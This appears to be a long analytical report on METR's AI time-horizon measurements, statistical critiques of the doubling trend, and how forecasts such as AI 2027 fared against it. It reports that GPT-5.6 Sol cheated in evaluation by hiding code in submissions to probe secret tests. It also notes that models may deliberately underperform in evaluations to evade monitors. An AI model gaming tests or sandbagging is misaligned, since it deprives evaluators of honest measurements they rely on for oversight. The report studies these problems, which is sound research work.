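The choice of scaffold could matter more. The options include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and sees the result. When METR compared its old and new evaluation software, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, and the other three models showed no clear difference. On the January suite, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. These differences are small compared with the error ranges in the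 table.

Each attempt also has a time limit and a token limit. A limit set too low would cut off attempts at long tasks first, which would lower the measured horizon and could look like a plateau. METR checks the token budget after the runs to catch this.

The review for cheating has had a much larger effect. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff flag suspicious attempts, and several people then review each one and decide whether to change its score.

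GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the choice of rule decided the result. In some cases, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a task's secret tests. R&D World gives the three estimates that METR calculated:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |
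| Discard | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |

The first two figures differ by a factor of about 24, which is more than 16 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. Discarding the cheating attempts removes the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needs, so it does not solve the problem. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. But 11.3 hours could easily be too low, because the standard rule gives an agent no credit for a task it cheated on, even if it could have solved the task honestly. The 270-hour figure errs the other way, because it assumes the agent would have honestly solved every task on which its cheating succeeded.

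METR did this evaluation before release under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. That is reason for some caution about what the summary leaves out, although its main finding was unflattering to OpenAI.

### The November 2026 update

METR replaced the saturated suite on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite, TH2, adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. Faisal reports GPT-6 Astra's time horizon as a working week, which the table lists as about 40 hours.

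Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is no faster than the rates from the start of the year. METR's January figures for models since 2024 were 89 and 109 days, and AGI Progress Journal fitted a curve on which the doubling time had reached 77 days and was still shrinking. The November estimate doesn't support the idea that growth kept accelerating through 2026, but it doesn't rule that out either, because its interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months includes all of these rates.

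One likely reason METR relied mostly on estimates for the new suite is that timing people on long tasks takes so many hours of skilled work. Suppose METR wanted three successful baselines for a 100-hour task. About half of the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the original study succeeded, so METR would need about six attempts, or 600 hours if each took the full time. The 2,529 hours of baselines behind the original study would cover only four such tasks.

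The doubling time could be wrong because it relies on estimates of task length. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. If METR's estimates were twice the true length for the longest tasks but accurate for the shorter ones, one of that year's 3.3 doublings would not be real, and the true doubling time would be 5.1 months. If the longest tasks were instead twice as long as METR estimated, the true doubling time would be 2.8 months. Either error would change the rate considerably, but the horizon would still be growing.

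Cheating will probably remain a problem with longer tasks, and a model could also do badly on purpose. METR said in its early 2026 progress report that capable models may do this in evaluations, and that it had improved the automated monitors meant to catch it. If a model did so undetected, the measured horizon would be too low and growth would seem slower than it was.

Cotra raises the more basic concern that task length may stop being a good measure of difficulty once tasks last for weeks. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before, but they can split a month-long project and nearly always split one that takes years. If most long projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing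 a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague of hers has suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead of one person.

METR also added tasks that require judgement, on which models did much worse, but these are separate from the horizon trend.

### Whether growth has stalled or reversed

So far the series contains no stall. As a rough check, the November trend line, which stands at about 43 hours, can be compared with the readings that METR took on the earlier suite:

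| Starting point | Horizon then | Months to November 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 15 | 4.2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 12 | 4.0 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 9 | 4.9 months |

All three doubling times are longer than 3.6 months but much shorter than the seven months that would suggest a stall. They also depend on a change of suite partway through, and the last row starts from a reading that may be too high. If Opus 4.6's horizon was the 7.2 hours Barry found using only private tasks, the doubling time since February is 3.5 months.

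A short pause could still have gone unnoticed. Growth from 12 to 43 hours takes 6.6 months at the predicted rate, but it took nine, so growth could have stopped for more than two months. A pause that long would be far too short to count as a stall, and METR could not reliably measure the leading models for most of the nine months.

The series doesn't show a reversal either. Several models scored lower than an older rival. Claude Opus 4, for example, came out a month after o3 and had a slightly shorter horizon. These gaps are small compared with the error ranges, and they are between models from different companies. Within each company, the newer flagship almost always scored higher. On the 2025 suite, Anthropic's models went from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 86 for Opus 4, 114 for Opus 4.1 and 289 for Opus 4.5. The closest case to a reversal among the leading models is GPT-5.6 Sol,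 which scored 11.3 hours four months after Opus 4.6 reached 12. But the size and even the direction of that difference depend on how METR scores cheating, and the lower score comes from only one developer.

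## Statistical re-examinations of the trend

The way METR estimates the points on its chart could in principle create the trend. An agent's score on a task suite can only range from zero to 100%, and METR converts that score into hours using tasks that range in length from a second to more than a day. If agents' scores rose by the same few percentage points each year, their horizons could still double at regular intervals, because the tasks they newly passed each year would be several times as long as those they newly passed the year before. The doublings are meaningful only if longer tasks are harder for AI, and by about the same amount for each doubling in length.

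### Whether each doubling is equally hard

Researchers who design exams have a standard method called item response theory, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues borrowed the idea but used the time humans take to complete a task as a stand-in for its difficulty, rather than estimating difficulty from the results.

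Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether that stand-in works. The two Berkeley statisticians took METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and replaced the logarithm of human time in METR's formula with a flexible curve f:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is the model's ability and β is the same for every model. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can rise steeply or level off but cannot fall. If METR's assumption is right, f should come out as a straight line.

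The difficulty of tasks for AI models rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the time people take to do them, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where the line is almost flat. Tasks at the top of that range take people 15 times as long as tasks at the bottom, but AI models find them only slightly harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

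Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the spline was just fitting noise by repeatedly fitting it to about four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. The spline did better than a straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era, and some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the spline and the straight line nearly coincide.

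The claim of a constant rate is therefore weaker for horizons in hours than for the ability behind them. Growth from GPT-2's two seconds to the 43 hours of the November 2026 trend line takes about 16 doublings, and almost four of those are in the flat stretch, where they required little additional ability. But when Nguyen and Fithian plotted their ability estimates on a suitable scale, the points matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart seems to have tracked ability well but given misleading times in minutes for models in the middle of the range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. None of their fits uses release dates, so the fitting procedure can't have built in a steady rise over time.

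The flat stretch also matters little for current forecasts, because every record-setting model since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has had a horizon above 30 minutes, and f is nearly straight from there to the end of the old suite.

METR's choice of a logistic curve also has a modest effect. In his March note for METR, Barry refitted Claude Opus 4.6's results with about ten other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks and some with no fixed shape. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%, which is about two months of growth at the November rate. Opus 4.6 was the model most sensitive to the choice of curve, because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

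### Errors in the human times

METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, even when it comes from one or two people's times or a researcher's guess. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in these lengths through to the final results. The confidence intervals on the horizons widened by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would rise to 4.0 at most.

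The doubling time is robust because many errors affect all tasks in the same way. If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR recorded, every horizon is also 2.3 times as long, so the trend line moves up without becoming steeper. ErnestScribbler chose that factor because it is the typical spread between one person's time and another's. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would make the date for any given horizon a little over four months earlier.

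METR's treatment of failed attempts has a smaller effect. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task would take them more than six hours, but METR leaves that attempt out of the average. Counting such attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, so models would have reached any given horizon one to two months earlier than METR estimated. Kwa acknowledged in his January note for METR that counting them would increase the estimated task lengths, but he defended leaving them out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with a task's length.

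An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it changes the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, that stronger people may have done the harder tasks. Suppose the people METR timed were 10% faster, relative to an average professional, for each doubling in a task's true length. A task twice as long would then take them only 1.8 times as long, and METR would record about 0.85 doublings per true doubling. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to a true one of just over three. This bias would therefore make the trend understate growth, which would not support critics who think it exaggerates.

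Kwa argues that errors that vary with task length hardly affect the long-run trend, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If METR's times for the longest tasks were wrong by a factor of two, the long-run rate would be off by only about 8%. The same error would matter far more over a single year, which contains only three or four doublings. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has raised this problem about the 2025 acceleration. The long-run trend is therefore better established than the recent speed-up.

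### Curves that level off

The steady doubling could also be the early part of an S-shaped curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a symmetrical S-curve, or sigmoid, to METR's horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025. They placed the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve, but placed the inflection point far in the future.

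The difference probably comes largely from how each team measured error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is about 17 minutes, which outweighs almost any error on GPT-2, whose horizon is two seconds. Their curve therefore fits the last few models closely and is little affected by the early ones. By their measure, the curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are unfair, because the methods minimise different errors and because they tested each curve on the data used to fit it.

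A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so the ceiling of their curve can be estimated. A sigmoid with its inflection point in June 2025 that passes near METR's figures for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max levels off a little below four hours. Extended backwards, the same curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute, while METR measured 3.5 minutes.

METR usually responds to proposed ceilings by saying that it has seen no sign of a slowdown and that early data cannot establish a ceiling. Later estimates support this. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, published two months before the paper appeared, was 4 hours 49 minutes. This was already above the paper's ceiling, although the estimate's error range included the ceiling. METR's January suite gave higher horizons for recent models, which would raise the ceiling to nearly six hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about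 40 hours is far above that.

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which treats AI capability as the product of two S-curves. One curve represents the base language model and has its inflection point in November 2024. The other represents reasoning, which developers train by having models work through problems step by step, and has its inflection point in June 2026. The combined model stays close to METR's original trend until about July 2026 and then levels off. With a seven-month doubling time, that trend reaches only about 5.4 hours in July 2026. Both curves would by then be at or above half their maximum, so their product could rise at most fourfold, to roughly 20 hours. GPT-6 Astra has also passed that limit, although the comparison is rough because the task suite changed.

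The general argument behind the second model is harder to dismiss. If each technology eventually levels off, continued exponential growth requires a supply of new ones. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first and flattens after the last inflection. In this simplified form, the growth rate can only fall, because each component contributes less as it matures, but METR's data show the rate rising after 2024. The version Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can accelerate, because it treats reasoning as a bonus added to what the base model already does. It doesn't predict whether another technology will follow, and they leave that question to experts in the field.

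### Curves that speed up

The opposite possibility is that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes of growth to METR's January data with an item response model. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts are years apart:

| Shape of growth | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
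|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, with steady acceleration | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. Fitting it to the data barely changed the date implied by Moss's starting assumptions, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

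A change in doubling times too small to detect now can greatly alter the long-run forecast. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, the first three would take 9.8 months, compared with 10.8 at a constant rate. METR could not detect a difference that small. Yet infinitely many doublings would take only three years in total, by which time the horizon would be infinite. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, this would take six years. Kwa notes that a parameter of this kind in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

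The readings since Moss's analysis fit plain exponential growth well. Moss's exponential model had a doubling time of 4.3 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from GPT-5.2's 6.6 hours in December 2025 to 39 hours in November 2026, close to both GPT-6 Astra's score and METR's trend line. At AGI Progress Journal's 77-day doubling time, it would have grown from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to more than 140 by November, even without further acceleration. These comparisons span a change of suite, and they don't rule out a mild acceleration.

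The faster growth since 2024 may instead have been a single step up to a new steady rate. The research group Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability accelerated at about the time developers released the first reasoning models in 2024. It warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is hard to check, because developers train reasoning models on tasks with checkable answers. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January suite, calculates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year afterwards. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, when reasoning training takes up a large share of computing spending and developers can no longer expand it so quickly. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

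Much faster growth appears if the definition of a horizon changes. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that people also fail many long tasks, and defines the horizon as the length up to which an AI is more reliable than METR's human participants. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. If the AI has a 50% horizon h₁ and slope β₁, and people have h₂ and β₂, the two success curves cross at the length t given by

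ln t = (β₁ ln h₁ − β₂ ln h₂) / (β₁ − β₂)

As the two slopes become similar, the denominator approaches zero and t can become enormous. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports one such result, equal to more than 800,000 years. The measure's inventor concedes that its horizons are quite sensitive to the human data, but says stronger human results would delay the projected date for matching people only from early to late 2026. Comparing AI with people's real success rates is reasonable, but a measure that can produce a horizon this long is of little use for estimating a growth rate.

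### Why success falls with task length

All of these curves describe how horizons grow over time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asks why an agent succeeds less often on longer tasks in the first place. Suppose it has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake during each minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

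p = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task of length h has a 25% chance of completing one of length 2h. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.32h.

The model needs only one number per agent, while METR's needs two. Ord judged by eye that it fitted METR's early data about as well. It also explains why 50% and 80% horizons had been doubling at the same rate. If the failure rate halves every seven months, the horizon at every success rate doubles every seven months.

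Measured 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 0.25 of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered within the margin of error. GPT-5's was 0.19, and Barry's figures for Opus 4.6 imply about 0.1. The full curves for GPT-5 show where the model goes wrong:

| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | METR's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 95% | 90% |
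| 26 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 74% | 67% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |

GPT-5 fails more short tasks and passes more long ones than it would if its failure rate were constant. As Ord anticipated, one reason is that some tasks are inherently easier per minute than others. The average success rate over easy and hard tasks therefore falls more slowly with length than it would if all tasks had the same constant failure rate.

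Repeated attempts at the same task support this explanation. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a model either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one. If each attempt were an independent draw from METR's fitted curve, the figure would be about 60%. If all tasks shared a constant failure rate, six attempts at a task of exactly the horizon length would agree only 3% of the time. Many failures therefore seem to come from something in the task that the model can't do, and fewer from slips that could happen at any minute.

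Barry also tested a Weibull curve, which extends Ord's model by letting the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on. On tasks not used for fitting, it predicted results about as well as METR's logistic curve. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted them best. If one steepness fits all models, the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, and the slower growth estimated for the 80% horizon is mostly noise. When steepness varies by model, the 80% horizon grew only about fivefold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, while the 50% horizon grew twelvefold.

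Even the level of the 80% horizon is in dispute. Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random, compared with METR's 15 minutes. Moss attributed the gap to some tasks being far harder than others of the same length. METR's researchers replied that their curve already reflects this variation, since they fit it to all the tasks at each length. A statistician who works with METR had built a statistical model similar to Moss's and got 80% horizons for recent AI models about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in estimated task times for real differences in difficulty. Moss withdrew the claim that METR's figure describes only tasks of average difficulty, but the two statistical models' estimates still differ widely.

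Ord also noticed that people do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. METR's participants succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would put them at 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better than AI at recovering from mistakes, or, as Ord cautions, the average may combine people of different skill. On METR's fitted curve, GPT-5 has a 15% chance of success at eight times its own horizon, so the difference between people and AI may be fairly small.

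### Work that can be split

These re-analyses all measure difficulty by human time. Cotra doubts that this measure will still work for long projects that people can divide up. In Nguyen and Fithian's terms, she expects the curve linking human time to difficulty to flatten again at the long end. They sketch such a curve too, and see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks longer than 30 hours. On a flat stretch, a small improvement in ability could raise a model's horizon from 80 hours to thousands, much as the horizons of GPT-4-era models rose quickly from 2 minutes to 30 minutes.

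Cotra's evidence is that by March 2026 agents had written a C compiler and ported a large computer game, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The best measured horizon at the time was about 12 hours. These projects had unusually precise specifications, so they are not typical of METR's tasks. But Cotra thinks groups of agents could go further, with some acting as managers who divide up the work and others carrying it out. Agents are cheap to run and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, which would partly make up for no single agent understanding the whole project. This approach would not suit some long projects, such as a mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture.

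A 1,000-hour project made up of 25 separate 40-hour parts would take one person about half a year, but 25 people could finish it in a week, plus the time needed to coordinate them. METR's method would give its length as 1,000 hours, but it would be little more than 40 hours if measured by how long a large team would take.

Whether an agent with a 40-hour horizon could complete this project depends on whether someone can catch its mistakes. With a 50% chance on each part, the chance of getting all 25 right the first time is about one in 33 million. If the agent could check each part and retry the failures, with a 50% chance on every new attempt, it would need only about 50 attempts in total. But repeated attempts at the same task usually give the same result. If the agent always failed a third of the parts, as GPT-5 did with tasks near its horizon, about eight would stay unfinished however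 often it tried. Someone would have to divide those parts differently or do them by hand.

If METR's 200-hour tasks are easy to divide and check, a well-organised group of agents could meet the prediction of a 200-hour horizon by July 2027 without the growth in individual ability that the trend line implies. Such a group could also do some projects that take people months, well before the trend predicts.

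## Forecasts made from the trend and how they turned out

People have used METR's trend to make forecasts for specific dates since March 2025, and enough of those dates have passed to show how such forecasts tend to miss. A convenient comparison is the line that Kinniment and colleagues fitted in November 2026, which gives a task horizon of about 43 hours for that month and about 56 hours by the end of December.

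### Forecasts of the horizon itself

METR made the first forecast, predicting from its long-run trend that AI models would reach a one-month task horizon no earlier than mid-2028. That is at least a year later than the current trend implies. Models had improved faster in 2024 and 2025, and extrapolating from that rate gave a date of early 2027, which looks a few months too early.

Some people expected much faster progress in 2025. In Greenblatt's fast scenario, models would handle eight-hour tasks by August, but GPT-5 scored 2 hours 17 minutes that month. The best models passed eight hours between December, when GPT-5.2 scored 6.6 hours, and February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours, so the fast scenario was about half a year early.

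A graph published with *AI 2027* also forecast faster growth than occurred. In *tdko's shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, tdko read the graph as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's was about 25 minutes, and tdko could not see how any model would reach eight times that length that year. No model did, and in February 2026 Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was still only about 1.2 hours.

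Greenblatt's forecast after GPT-5 proved too slow. By his count the horizon had doubled every 135 days so far in 2025, but he thought this might reflect a one-time jump with o3, so he forecast a doubling time of 170 days for the next two years. That put a two-week horizon, 80 hours, around the start of 2028. It also implied about 15 hours for November 2026, or 23 hours starting from METR's later estimate of 3.6 hours for GPT-5. The trend line is at two to three times those figures. Starting from METR's estimate and using his 135-day figure, he would have got 37 hours, which is quite close to the trend line.

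In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run rate implied a little under 20, and she raised this in case the faster rate was real. Seven weeks later, with Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, she guessed that agents would exceed 100 hours by December, if METR could still measure them. The trend line's 56 hours is 2.3 times her first number and a little over half her second. The second guess assumed roughly the right growth rate, since going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December requires doubling every 3.4 months. Its starting point was weaker, because the estimate for Opus 4.6 falls to 7.2 hours without METR's public tasks. The same growth from 7.2 hours gives 60. Her January range held up better than she thought in March, since GPT-6 Astra's score of about 40 hours is at the 80th percentile of that range.

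Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters on a panel called LEAP expected the best 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Todd's own forecast of six hours, with a range of roughly five to nine, seemed on track in October.

Several people forecast a slowdown that has not happened so far. A LessWrong post from early 2026 expected growth to return to its old pace in 2026 or 2027. If the doubling time had returned to seven months at the start of 2026, the time horizon would have grown from GPT-5.2's 6.6 hours to about 20 hours by November, less than half the actual level. The post's window runs through 2027, so it could still prove right. Greenblatt had also expected 2026 to be a bit slower than 2025, because he attributed part of the 2025 gains to easy early wins in reinforcement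 learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. He dropped that view in the spring, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). A commenter in tdko's thread had predicted that models would fall below even the old seven-month trend line before they reached tasks of 8 to 16 hours. Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours when that line was at about 3.3 hours.

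| Forecast | Made | Prediction | Outcome | Direction of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, long-run rate | March 2025 | One-month horizon in mid-2028 at the earliest | Trend line gets there in June 2027 | Too slow by a year or more |
| METR, 2024–25 rate | March 2025 | One-month horizon in early 2027 | As above | Too fast by a few months |
| *AI 2027* graph | April 2025 | 80% horizon of 4 hours by end of 2025 | About 1.2 hours in February 2026 | Too fast |
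| Greenblatt's fast scenario | 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 hours | Too fast by about six months |
| Commenter in tdko's thread | 2025 | Below the seven-month line before 8 to 16 hours | Well above it at 12 hours | Too slow |
| Greenblatt's 170-day rate | August 2025 | 80 hours around January 2028 | Trend line gets there in February 2027 | Too slow by about a year |
| Most of the LEAP panel, from Todd | 2025 | 80% horizon of 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | Too slow by eight months |
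| Todd | 2025 | 80% horizon of 6 hours by end of 2026 | On track in October | Still open |
| Cotra, first forecast | January 2026 | 24 hours by end of 2026 | Trend line at 56 hours | Too slow |
| Cotra, second guess | March 2026 | Over 100 hours by end of 2026 | Trend line at 56 hours | Probably too fast |
| LessWrong post | Early 2026 | Return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 | Doubling time still 3.6 months | Too slow so far, open for 2027 |

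The rows that compare a forecast with the trend line are provisional, and a factor-of-two error in METR's measurements could explain the miss in either of Cotra's forecasts. The larger misses are harder to explain this way. Forecasters underestimated growth when they expected the old rate to return and overestimated it when they expected a sudden leap in 2025. Forecasts that extended the most recent rate were the most accurate.

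### How the *AI 2027* model turns a horizon into a date

Converting a horizon forecast into a date for automated AI research requires an additional rule. The AI Futures Project's timelines model is the best-known attempt at this conversion. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, which the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

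The calculation starts from the current 80% horizon, h0, and a required horizon, H, at which the authors think the milestone will arrive. The number of doublings between them is n = log2(H/h0). If every doubling takes T months, the wait is T · n. But the authors give weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. If each takes a fraction r of the time before it, the wait becomes

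months = T · (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

The next table applies both formulas to Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, which was 1.2 hours in February 2026. It assumes the first doubling takes four months, as Kokotajlo estimated that April, and uses r = 0.9 as an illustration. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Required 80% horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | June 2028 | November 2027 |
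| 1 year | September 2029 | May 2028 |
| 3 years | March 2030 | July 2028 |
| 30 years | April 2031 | October 2028 |
| Infinite | Never | June 2029 |

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the model's most bullish author, required a task horizon of one year for the Automated Coder, and his median date for reaching it was mid-2028. The simplified calculation gives almost the same date with acceleration and a date more than a year later without it. The full model also tracks the computing power and research effort behind each improvement, and it lets AI speed up research before the milestone arrives.

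Automating coding still leaves the rest of AI research to be automated, so forecasters add time for the remaining gaps. A second method in the original *AI 2027* forecast started with the predicted date at which AI would master the research problems in RE-Bench, then added a delay for each thing the benchmark leaves out, such as very large codebases and work without quick feedback.

Greenblatt's August 2025 forecast has the same structure. Going from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes to one month takes about 8.6 doublings, or four years at 170 days each. He then allowed roughly two years for AI to go from month-long benchmark tasks to automating research engineering, and another 3 to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research. That puts the automation of AI research between late 2031 and early 2033. The last two steps, which time horizons don't measure, make up more than a third of the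 forecast period.

The superexponential curve drew the heaviest criticism. In June 2025 the blogger titotal objected that such a curve reaches an infinite horizon within a few years almost regardless of what AI can do today, so the result comes mostly from assuming that curve. The figures in the table support this objection. Raising the required horizon from one month to 30 years delays the milestone by almost three years at a constant rate, but by only 11 months when each doubling is 10% faster than the last. The forecast's case for the curve is Kwa's argument about fully general AI, which doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is.

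The other dispute was over the graph. One of the model's authors replied in tdko's thread that the curve was a simplified version of the model, apologised, and agreed that critics could reasonably judge the team by it. The author added that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the model's central path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later acknowledged that the graph contained an error. They scored progress on the 80% horizon at 0.66 times the predicted pace against the published curve and 1.04 times against a central path from the model.

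The forecast failed on the curve shown to readers but passed almost perfectly on another curve they had not seen. The graph did contain an error, and it was fair to grade both curves. But the authors had found their first replacement curves by selecting model runs that accelerate and reach a superhuman coder in 2027. A pass on a curve chosen this way is weak evidence for the model, because a wide enough spread of runs will usually contain some that fit.

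By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had largely accepted the criticism of the method. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it had "huge weaknesses". They said it was unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and that disagreements about acceleration could lead to vastly different predictions.

### How the authors' dates moved

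The title of *AI 2027* gives a misleading idea of what its authors expected. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained that 2027 was their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that their medians were somewhat later. The two can differ because there are more ways for a technology to be years late than years early. One of the authors had already said in tdko's thread in August that their median was later than the scenario when it came out, so the note does not appear to be an excuse added after a slow year.

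| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | Most likely 2027, median later | Median 2030 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even odds before 2029 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

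A Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone to reach than an Automated Coder, because a company would have to prefer AI alone to a team of the best human researchers without AI. The last revision is therefore larger than the difference between the dates.

Progress in 2025 gave the authors reasons to move their forecasts later. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software fixes, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research at the start of the scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that measurable progress overall was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A different averaging method gave 75% to 84%, but they considered it a worse indicator.

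In April the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts about a year and a half earlier, citing METR's January suite, three new models and a shorter doubling time, among other reasons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simplified accelerating calculation, the shorter doubling time makes the date 11 months earlier, and the lower requirement makes it only two months earlier. The revision was therefore based mainly on measurements, though the lower requirement was a judgement.

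The August update added a method that doesn't use the horizon. It is based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. If U is the uplift today, U* the uplift at the milestone and D the time in which U − 1 doubles, then

months to the milestone = D · log2((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of five months. These put the milestone 21 months away, in May 2028. If today's uplift is only 1.2, the date is a year later. A third method extrapolated AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the AI Futures Project conceded that its authors might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

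The August update also raised the scenario's grade to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. Some of that rise may come from the authors dropping older predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 that had gone badly. The scenario's forecasts fit data from real work far less well. Naam calculates that the scenario's 80% horizons are 111 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times those in Google's.

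### The November revision

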